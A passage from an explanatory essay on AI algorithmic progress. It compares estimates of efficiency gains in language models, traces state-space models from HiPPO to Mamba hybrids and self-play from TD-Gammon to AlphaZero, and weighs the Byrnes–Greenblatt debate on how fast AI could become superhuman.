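Byrnes uses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the core algorithm has improved little since 2018. He treats the transformer with well-chosen hyperparameters, including the Chinchilla correction, as one important idea. Beyond that, he counts a factor of two or three for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token. He adds a factor of less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and perhaps a factor of two for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out. Multiplying the upper figures gives 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9, a ninefold improvement, or about 30% a year.

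He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Programmers have made models run faster on particular chips, but these gains are limited because a chip can't exceed its rated speed. New forms of attention made long texts practical to process, which he considers very important but can't quantify. Better data raised performance without changing the learning algorithm. Training with human feedback and training models to reason at length changed what the models could do in ways that compute savings don't measure.

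As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy released with its training code. It matches GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of tests of reasoning and knowledge. GPT-2 took a week on 32 of Google's AI chips, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat took three hours on eight newer Nvidia chips and cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the factor might break down:

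| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the comparison shows that his account is possible but doesn't test it. He also says that he has no experience training language models. His example is still a useful warning that a large fall in price need not come mostly from better algorithms. The 600-fold reduction in seven years could have happened with only a fivefold improvement in algorithms.

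A later experiment gives Byrnes's split some support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy question sets. Newer datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15 over the whole period, or about 1.57 a year, much less than the 44 expected from multiplying the separate factors.

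The data had changed a lot. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the public copy of that collection has about nine billion tokens. The 2025 dataset drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out the text that improves a model most. This work resembles tuning in that it involved many experiments. But a learner that didn't depend on a huge body of text would gain less from it.

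### The case for faster progress

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the model hardly mattered. Many fixes prevent large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and a small experiment can't show their value. In Zhao and colleagues' results, for example, a network with 24 layers tolerated a change that a slightly deeper one didn't. Without such fixes, a developer might be unable to use a huge computer at all, so a saving of 20% or 50% would be the wrong measure of their value.

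The estimates also cover different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018 | about 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gains up to 2023, without better data | about 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Algorithms and data in pretraining | about 2.7 times |
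| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | about 10 times (range 2 to 50) |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything after that. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates of efficiency gains from 3 to 60 times a year, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times. Part of this spread is noise. One common method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses as a check, looks for newer models that match an older one's ability with less compute. Epoch AI notes that this method has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000 times a year because there were only a handful of models to compare.

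Ho argues for a gain of about ten times a year, citing several methods that all point to rapid progress, as well as particular comparisons. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did with about the same training compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, training models to reason at length helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

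Ho himself finds the total hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's software a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements both explain much of the difference, but he isn't sure they explain all of it. Distillation is also a poor guide to how fast a new method could mature, because somebody has to train the larger model first.

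Post-training is the best evidence that a long second interval can contain necessary work on methods. In this stage, OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human demonstrations and ratings so that it would follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ho and colleagues deliberately left post-training out of their measurements, and Byrnes counts it among the changes that can't be measured as gains in efficiency. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, the architecture, text and large computers already existed, but nobody had turned such a model into a general assistant. OpenAI took another two and a half years to release one. Post-training is better evidence than the small changes to the transformer itself for Greenblatt's objection that a simple core can still need years of development.

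## State-space models: from HiPPO in 2020 to hybrid language models

Like an LSTM, a state-space model reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size memory. But it updates that memory with a linear rule, which only multiplies and adds, so a graphics processor can work on all the steps of a training text at once. The work that turned these models into competitive deep networks began in 2020. Transformers, fast chips and huge datasets already existed by then, so a shortage of computing power or data explains little of the wait that followed.

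### One equation, two ways to compute it

Control engineers describe a rocket or a chemical plant by its state, a list of numbers that captures everything about the past that matters for the future. Rudolf Kalman put much of control theory into this form around 1960. In a linear model, the current state *x* and the input *u* determine how fast the state changes, and the output *y* is a weighted sum of the state's numbers:

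*x*′(*t*) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*)

In a neural network, training adjusts a state-space model's matrices *A*, *B* and *C*. Each layer runs many of these models side by side, with nonlinear units between the layers.

Text and digital recordings come in separate steps, so a program first has to turn the equation for a rate of change into a rule for the next state. This conversion, called discretization, depends on a step size Δ. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, used a standard formula, in which *I* is the matrix equivalent of the number 1:

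*x*ₖ = *Āx*ₖ₋₁ + *B̄u*ₖ

*Ā* = (*I* − Δ*A*/2)⁻¹(*I* + Δ*A*/2)

*B̄* = (*I* − Δ*A*/2)⁻¹Δ*B*

Suppose the state is a single number, *A* is −1, *B* and *C* are 1, and Δ is 0.1. Then *Ā* is 0.95/1.05 = 0.905 and *B̄* is 0.1/1.05 = 0.095. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 2, the state goes through these values:

1. 0.095 × 1 = 0.095
2. 0.905 × 0.095 + 0.095 × 0 = 0.086
3. 0.905 × 0.086 + 0.095 × 2 = 0.268

A program can also compute the last output directly from the inputs. Each input's contribution is multiplied by 0.905 at every step, so the latest input has a weight of 0.095, the one before it 0.086 and the one before that 0.078. The output is 0.078 × 1 + 0.086 × 0 + 0.095 × 2 = 0.268, as before. These weights form a filter as long as the sequence, and sliding it along the inputs is a convolution, which a processor can compute for all positions at once. Training uses the convolution, while text generation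 uses the step-by-step form because each new word then requires only the latest state.

### HiPPO and S4

The matrix *A* is hard to choose. A poor choice makes the memory fade within a few steps or grow without limit. *HiPPO* (2020) derived suitable matrices from a theory of memory in which the state holds the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the input's history. Using more coefficients makes the approximation finer. For a state of three numbers, the rows of the best-known HiPPO matrix are (−1, 0, 0), (−1.73, −2, 0) and (−2.24, −3.87, −3).

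*Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (October 2021) was the first to test the HiPPO matrix in a deep network. The task was sequential MNIST, in which a network reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one by one. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, the network got 60% right with a random matrix *A* and 98% with the HiPPO matrix.

That network needed too much memory and computing time for general use. A month later, Gu and colleagues introduced S4, which splits the HiPPO matrix into two simpler parts to avoid multiplying the full matrix by itself thousands of times. For a layer of size 512, this cut memory use from 13,140 to 33.5 megabytes and made training 30 times faster.

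S4 outperformed every competing model on the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 steps. In the hardest task, Path-X, a network processes a 128-by-128 image one pixel at a time and predicts whether a line connects two markers. All earlier models had done no better than chance, while S4 got 88% right. The approach had become competitive on long sequences 15 months after HiPPO.

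Gu and colleagues also tested how much the starting matrix mattered. They trained small networks to classify photographs by reading them one pixel at a time, starting from different matrices and letting training adjust them. Every network learned its training images perfectly, but accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 percentage points depending on the starting matrix.

### Theory or settings

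At first nobody could explain why the HiPPO matrix worked in S4. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Train Your HiPPO* that the theory had produced the matrix for a system whose rule changes over time, whereas S4 applies the same rule at every step. They explained why it worked and used the explanation to improve S4. Its average on the Long Range Arena rose from 80.5% to 86.1%, which removed more than a quarter of the errors, and its accuracy on Path-X rose to 96%. They kept the same model and changed only minor hyperparameters, using the theory to decide which ones.

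Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, then asked whether the theory was necessary at all. Their group included Albert Gu, who had helped to create both HiPPO and S4. They began with an ordinary recurrent network inside S4's surrounding architecture and changed it step by step:

| Version | Photographs | Nested lists | Short version of Path-X |
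|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tanh network | 69.9% | 43.9% | chance |
| Without the tanh | 72.2% | 50.4% | chance |
| With a diagonal matrix of complex numbers | 86.5% | 58.8% | chance |
| Size and angle as separate parameters | 85.4% | 60.5% | 65.4% |
| Sizes forced to stay below 1 | 87.2% | 59.4% | 93.5% |
| Tuned starting sizes | 88.1% | 59.4% | 94.4% |
| Rescaled inputs (the linear recurrent unit) | 89.0% | 60.2% | 95.1% |
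| S4, as published | 91.1% | 59.6% | 94.2% |

With a diagonal matrix, each step multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, independently of the others. The factor is a complex number whose size determines how fast a memory fades and whose angle determines how fast it oscillates. After 1,000 steps, a size of 0.99 leaves 0.004% of the original signal, and a size of 0.999 leaves 37%. Small differences in an LSTM's forget gate have the same large effect over long sequences.

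But when the state hardly fades, inputs accumulate in it. If the size is *r* and the inputs are random, the average square of the state settles at 1/(1 − *r*²) times that of a single input, which is about 50 times for 0.99 and 500 times for 0.999. Orvieto and colleagues compensated by multiplying each input by √(1 − *r*²) at the start of training. For Path-X they also had to start with small angles, between 0 and π/10, so that the state didn't oscillate too many times over 16,384 steps. The network got 94.2% right with both changes, compared with 96.4% for S4, and failed if either change was left out.

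"Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences" concludes that HiPPO theory was fundamental to the field's development but was not the main source of S4's success. S4's formulas happened to supply good initial settings. With a typical step size of 0.001, a common version of S4 starts with eigenvalues that have magnitudes of about 0.9995 and small angles, and the step size also scales down the inputs.

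Removing the tanh changed the design, but most of the later steps were changes to parametrization and starting values that people could have tried decades earlier. Finding them was still hard. Orvieto and colleagues knew from S4 that a linear network could solve these tasks, and they had its settings to compare with their own. They treated the usual starting weights as roughly stable, but *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (2025) shows that these weights become unstable over long sequences. For instance, a signal multiplied by 1.01 at each step grows about 21,000-fold after 1,000 steps.

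The starting date depends on which idea counts as the core insight. If it was the HiPPO matrix, the date is 2020, but some of the most successful later models cannot use that matrix. They kept the linear recurrence, and Eric Martin and Chris Cundy had shown in 2017 how to run one in parallel. Starting from their work would add three years. The intervals given here start with HiPPO because it began the line of work that first made linear recurrent networks competitive.

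### Selecting what to remember

S4 applies the same rule to every token, so a filler word pushes out old memories just as much as a name does. That does little harm with pixels or sound, but it hurts with text. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) introduced a layer designed for language, called H3. A year later, Albert Gu and Tri Dao simplified that design in *Mamba* (2023) and added selection, which makes the rule depend on the current token:

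*h*ₜ = e^(Δₜ*A*) *h*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ*B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *h* is the state and *x* is the input. If *A* is −1 and the network sets Δₜ to 0.01 for a filler word, the state keeps 99% of its value and the word enters with a weight of 0.01. If it sets Δₜ to 3 for an important name, the state keeps 5% and the name enters with a weight of 3. Δₜ serves the same purpose as the LSTM's forget and input gates, except that it doesn't depend on the layer's previous output.

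Because selection makes the update rule vary from token to token, no single filter can replace the steps. But two steps of a linear rule still combine into one step of the same form, so a processor can merge steps in pairs and keep merging the results, covering 1,024 steps in ten rounds. With selection, Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters matched or beat transformers on standard language tests.

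In May 2024, *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) showed that these models are closely related to attention. With *C* as the queries, *B* as the keys and *x* as the values, the output is a form of attention without the softmax, in which older tokens count for less. The paper also introduced Mamba-2, a new version that replaced the matrix *A* with a single number for each block of the state, which made its core layer two to eight times faster.

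The resulting update is nearly the same as the one for the xLSTM's matrix memory, although one group started from control theory and the other from the LSTM. A third group reached a similar update by removing the softmax from attention, which produced designs called linear attention.

### An equal comparison at eight billion parameters

The first large models to mix Mamba layers with attention, including Jamba and Zamba, appeared in early 2024. Nobody had yet compared such a hybrid with a transformer of the same size and training data at that scale. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA paper coauthored by Gu and Dao, compared models of about eight billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, four attention layers and 28 layers that process each token separately.

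| Model, after 3.5 trillion tokens | Average on 12 tasks | MMLU, with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.2% | 50.1% |
| Mamba-2 only | 54.7% | 48.7% |
| Hybrid | 55.8% | 53.6% |

The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 tasks, and Waleffe and colleagues predicted that it would generate tokens up to eight times faster after a long text. They used the same hyperparameters for every model, after small trials suggested that Mamba's best settings resembled the transformer's. So the hybrid won with almost no tuning of its training recipe, though its layer pattern came from a search. In networks of 130 million parameters, the loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention.

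The pure Mamba models were worse than the transformer at finding a phone number in a list of names and numbers. The transformer was almost always right for lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of the longest texts in its training. The pure Mamba models began to fail at about 500 tokens, although their answers often had several digits right. The difference may be partly due to memory size. The pure Mamba-2 model's state holds about 59 million numbers however long the text is, whereas the transformer stores about 262,000 for every token, so its memory is larger after 225 tokens. But size isn't the whole explanation, because the pure models still fell short when the prompt began with the name to look up and they therefore didn't need to remember the whole list.

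The choice of test also mattered. After 1.1 trillion tokens, pure Mamba-2 scored 29% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the transformer scored 46%. When Waleffe and colleagues hid the options and measured the probability each model gave to the text of each answer, Mamba-2 scored 38% and the transformer 39%. The pure model had learned about as much but was worse at connecting an answer to its letter. Someone who relied on the standard format at that stage could have dismissed a promising design.

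### The hybrids of 2025 and 2026

Within two years, companies were using such layers in some of the largest open models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists the layers of several model families. The ratio for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from a company statement in *Kimi K3开放日*, on the business news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

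| Model | Parameters | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H (2025) | 8 billion | Mamba-2 | 6 |
| Nemotron-H (2025) | 56 billion | Mamba-2 | 5.4 |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | 48 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | about 3 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 397 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 |

Like Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid, the smaller Nemotron-H has 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are forms of linear attention. Before storing a value under a key, they subtract what the memory already returns for that key, so new information replaces the old instead of blending with it. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear.

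NVIDIA's newest model family consists mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the largest model, with 550 billion parameters, is about as accurate as other leading open models. It also reports that the model generates text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, but only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. These figures somewhat overstate Nemotron's speed advantage, because NVIDIA ran its own model on its own software and the others on a different program.

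No published model without attention competes at this level. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a pure state-space model beat a transformer by 2.2 points on average, but the comparison was at 1.5 billion parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain state-space layers. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping some attention, which is that purely linear models lose some of their ability to retrieve exact details. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in a hybrid, the linear layers help build the query and the attention layers then look up the answer.

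Hybrids haven't replaced the alternatives either. Marin, an open model with 535 billion parameters that finished pretraining in November 2026, has no state-space layers. Three of every four layers reduce computation by restricting attention to the most recent 2,048 tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

In language, just under four years passed between HiPPO and the controlled comparison of June 2024, in which the best model still contained some attention. The next interval was about two years, if it ends with the large hybrids of 2026. Researchers spent much of the total time developing new ideas, such as S4's algorithm and selection. Settings mattered a great deal at first, but once researchers had a good starting matrix, retuning brought much smaller gains.

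### Competing with a tuned incumbent

S4 would have been a major advance in language modeling in 2016, when LSTMs were the standard. On a large collection of Wikipedia articles, it reached a perplexity of 20.95 (lower is better), compared with 29.2 for the best LSTM-based model listed by Gu, Goel and Ré. But a transformer of the same size did slightly better, at 20.51.

A new architecture also has to work well with the software and hardware used for transformers. Graphics processors have special units for multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a transformer does. The original Mamba made poor use of these units, and Waleffe and colleagues left it out of their longest training run because it trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2. Mamba-2 suits the chips better, but according to Lahoti and colleagues, it gave up some flexibility and performs worse than the original when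 both use the same computing resources to generate text. Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines.

Lahoti and colleagues found that even when these models generate text, which should be their strong point, much of the chip sits idle while the state moves in and out of memory. Their Mamba-3 uses that idle time to do up to four times as much arithmetic per step at about the same speed. In October 2026, *ReplaySSM* (Dao, 2026) made four hybrids generate text 1.20 to 1.47 times faster by writing the state to memory less often. NVIDIA (2026) was still publishing faster programs for Mamba-2 that month, more than two years after the design appeared. Moonshot's program for Kimi Delta Attention processes prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the earlier public one.

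Transformers also have the advantage that researchers know a great deal about training them and can start from many trained models, as Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Attention to Mamba*. The team therefore transferred a trained transformer's abilities to a pure Mamba model instead of training one from scratch. Earlier direct attempts had lost much of the original's performance. With a better-founded initialization, the team's model reached a perplexity of 14.01, close to the transformer's 13.86.

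These handicaps can outweigh an improvement. If a new layer needs half as many operations as attention but its software runs at a third of the speed, training takes 1.5 times as long, and a company has little reason to switch. State-space models were vulnerable to this because their accuracy was within a few points of the transformer's. A method that needed a hundredth of the operations would still train about 33 times faster than attention on the same software.

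## Self-play learning: from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

Unlike a language model, which begins by imitating text that people wrote, a self-play program learns without human examples. It starts with random moves, plays against itself and learns from which side wins. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn from scratch in a similar way. His preferred analogy is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) through self-play.

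### A value estimate and a tree search

A game of Go can last more than 200 moves and ends in a single result, so a program needs to work out which moves helped. One solution is a value estimate, a number between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win) that predicts the outcome from a given position. The oldest way to train it, temporal-difference learning, compares successive estimates. If the program rates its position at 0.4 and then at 0.1 two moves later, it lowers the first estimate slightly towards the second.

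DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero combined a value estimate with a search through possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that gives each position a value and each legal move a probability. Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. The score of a move is

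*Q* + *cP*√*T* / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the average value found after that move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *T* is the total for all moves from the same position. The hyperparameter *c* controls how much the search explores. Suppose there are two legal moves, *c* is 1, and 16 simulations have finished:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Score |
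|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 13 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 4/14 = 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.6 |

The next simulation tries B. If the average values stay the same, B will have had about 72 of the first 100 simulations. Training then moves the network's probability for B from 0.3 towards 0.72, and moves its value for the position towards the final result of the game. The loss for each position is

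*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the result, *v* is the network's value, and the sum compares each move's share of the simulations, π, with the network's probability, *p*. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets.

### Twenty-three years to a strong Go program

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon in 1992. Its neural network learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself, and by 1994 Tesauro had reported master-level play. The first interval, from building the system to master-level play, was therefore at most two years. Arthur Samuel had used an early form of temporal-difference learning for checkers decades before, but later systems kept TD-Gammon's combination of self-play and a neural network.

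In Go it was 23 years. NeuroGo, a self-play network from 1996, and RLGO, a simpler learner described in 2012, both reached only a weak amateur level. In 2006, Rémi Coulom introduced the kind of tree search that AlphaGo Zero uses. It brought other programs to a strong amateur level, but they relied on hand-designed patterns.

Learned chess programs got further and then stalled. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists several. KnightCap, described in 2000, reached human master level after training against a strong computer opponent. Meep started from random weights in 2009 and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Giraffe played at about the same level in 2015. Conventional programs had already surpassed the world champion in 1997, using faster evaluation formulas that experts had refined by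 hand.

Tuning TD-Gammon's settings could not have closed this gap. AlphaGo Zero's network used batch normalization and residual connections, both introduced in 2015. Its first full run produced 4.9 million games in three days. At 200 moves a game, the searches alone took about 2.5 × 10²² operations. A mid-1990s computer doing 100 million operations a second would have needed about eight million years to complete them.

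### Two years from professional to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the first strong Go program, did learn from people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two networks, one for choosing moves and another for evaluating positions. The move-choosing network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board. Silver and colleagues note that people had thought this was at least a decade away.

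DeepMind then improved the program quickly. In the Elo system, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Version | Date | Learned from human games | Chips used in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Yes | 48 Google AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Yes | 4 Google AI chips | 4,858 |
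| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | October 2017 | No | 4 Google AI chips | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of its first training run, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

New network designs produced much of this progress. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same self-play games, adding residual connections raised the program's rating by more than 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A network of the final design trained on human games predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

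AlphaZero followed in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go separately, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games. It passed the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours, the champion chess program Stockfish in four and AlphaGo Lee in eight. In 100 games against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues reused AlphaGo Zero's search settings for all three games and adjusted only the random noise that encourages exploration. The method tuned for Go therefore needed almost no retuning for chess, although both are board games with exact rules.

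### How well tuned the first superhuman programs were

DeepMind tuned AlphaGo repeatedly during its development. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) focuses on the settings that govern play, such as how widely to search, because the team already had fairly reliable ways to tune network training. At first the team changed one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for each value. Each value took 6.7 hours to test on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days.

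Bayesian optimization needed less computing time. It fits a statistical model to the win rates measured so far and uses that model to pick the most promising combination to try next. Chen and colleagues played only 50 games per combination, which took about 20 minutes on the same hardware, so 300 combinations would take around four days.

Before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against an untuned copy from 50% to 66.5%, a gain of about 119 Elo points. According to the detailed results, this gain came from a better formula for dividing thinking time among moves, compared with a flat 30 seconds each. Two rounds of tuning the search settings, also before the match, produced win rates of 63.2% and 64.4%, worth 94 and 103 points. If the three gains were additive, they would total 316 points, about half the difference between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. But games between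 near-identical programs can exaggerate such gains.

AlphaGo's hand-picked settings were far from the best ones, and an automated search could find much of the missing strength in days. In some cases, nobody could have found the better values by adjusting one or even two settings at a time. Tuning also influenced the design. Earlier versions judged positions partly by playing out fast, crude games to the end, and the optimizer kept shifting weight from these games to the value network until the team dropped them.

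Training was wasteful too. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, which surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, compared with about 74 for ELF. That is the source of the 50-fold saving. ELF was a replication of AlphaZero, so the figure doesn't directly measure DeepMind's own efficiency, and KataGo's advantage over another replication, Leela Zero, was only about tenfold. Wu removed the main improvements one at a time in two-day runs to see how much longer training would take without each:

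| Improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some turns | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the failures from the training targets | 1.25 |
| Giving the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and the final owner of each point | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 |

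The factors multiply to 9.1. Wu suspects this is too low, because several improvements became more valuable as training went on, and attributes some of the remaining difference to implementation. The last two rows, which together contribute a factor of 2.6, depend on knowledge of Go. Even the general improvements may not carry over fully to other games, since *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that their usefulness depends on the game.

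Most of these are new ideas that no search over AlphaZero's existing settings would have found. One example is mixing deep and quick searches within each game. Deep searches give the network better moves to learn from, but the value estimate gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. Wu tried five fixed numbers of simulations per move, and all of them did worse than the mix.

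So the first superhuman Go programs succeeded despite using perhaps 10 to 50 times as much compute as they needed. DeepMind and Facebook could do this because they had thousands of chips. On the 27 or so processors that Wu used, ELF's training would have taken almost three years instead of 19 days. A small group with a new algorithm would have much more reason than a large company to fix such waste before its system worked at all.

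Further training didn't remove all of KataGo's weaknesses. Its later networks trained for over 15,000 processor-days, about 30 times as long as the version that beat ELF, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The paper describes opponents that were trained specifically to exploit KataGo's mistakes and could still beat it.

### From skilled human to superhuman

Byrnes argues that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman after that takes very little. He expects that brain-like AGI would likewise need only a trivial amount of extra research and some more training time to go from human level to strongly superhuman.

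Greenblatt replied that chess and Go programs took many years to cross the range of human ability, and that human examples and rules of thumb had already produced programs not much worse than people. Byrnes answered that the older Go programs correspond to today's language models, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new method. On that reading, the decades of slow progress came from the old approach. Greenblatt pointed out that the analogy then implies language models would already be doing a large share of human work when the new method arrived, and the new method would need a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake the best people. That is different from a sudden breakthrough in a basement. Byrnes calls the analogy imperfect.

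The two also disagree about how much "very little" is. Greenblatt places a skilled player two standard deviations above the median, better than about 98% of players, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 standard deviations above the median. He reads AlphaGo Zero's results as a gain of two to four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. Closing the gap of 5.5 standard deviations would then take 24 to 560 times as much compute (10^(5.5/4) to 10^(5.5/2)). Greenblatt gives a rounder range of 30 to 300 times.

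He reads the training curve as showing a rating of 2,400 at hour 15, roughly that of the thousandth-best human, and 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat above the best human. Between those points, compute increased by a factor of 2.7 and performance rose by about 1.9 standard deviations, or 4.5 per tenfold increase in compute. The upper point fits the published results, in which AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, at hour 36.

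Greenblatt warns that progress within one run can look too fast, partly because performance tends to jump when the learning rate falls. That probably didn't affect this stretch, because the learning rate first fell after 400,000 of the run's 700,000 steps, or about hour 41 if the steps were evenly spaced. His other concern is harder to dismiss: the larger network of the 40-day run seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

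The 40-day run also allows a rough check on the total. It produced 5.9 times as many games as the three-day run, with a network twice as deep, so it used about 12 times as much compute, or nearly 60 times what the shorter run had used by hour 15. Its final rating of 5,185 was achieved with more thinking time per move, but the 60-fold increase is well within Greenblatt's range.

Go may be an unusually favorable case. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimates that AI in general gains about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, based largely on language models' test results. At that rate, the same gap would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. He also suspects that Go programs would gain only about one standard deviation per tenfold increase if they couldn't search during play. Search certainly mattered for AlphaGo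 Zero, whose network had a rating of only 3,055 without it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that in the game Hex, compute used during play can replace some of the compute used for training.

A 60-fold increase in compute is large, but it does not necessarily require much research. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman strength in a single run without human intervention, which supports Byrnes's view of how much work is needed after a self-play method reaches skilled-human level. But it could practise quickly because the rules of Go let a program simulate any game exactly and determine the winner with certainty. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. An AI that had to learn to run a company or a laboratory would have no such simulator, and could take much longer to gather experience even if its algorithm needed no further changes.

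## What the six histories share and where they differ

The six ideas took zero to 40 years to become competitive, then another two to 23 years to produce a much stronger system. A long first interval did not predict a long second one.

| Idea | Core insight | First competitive result | Much stronger system | First interval (years) | Second interval (years) | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
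| Backpropagation | 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 2010, plain deep networks match the digit record | 2012, AlexNet | 40 | 2 | Lack of interest until 1986, then compute, data and settings |
| Convolutional networks | 1980, neocognitron | 1995, cheque reader | 2012, AlexNet | 15 | 17 | No suitable training method at first, then compute and data |
| Self-play | 1992, TD-Gammon | 1994, master-level backgammon | 2017, AlphaZero | 2 | 23 | Compute, and new network and search designs |
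| LSTM | 1995, gated memory cell | 2009, handwriting contests | 2016, Google's translator | 14 | 7 | Missing ideas, then compute |
| Transformer | 2017, attention-only network | 2017, translation records | 2020, GPT-3 | 0 | 3 | Scale |
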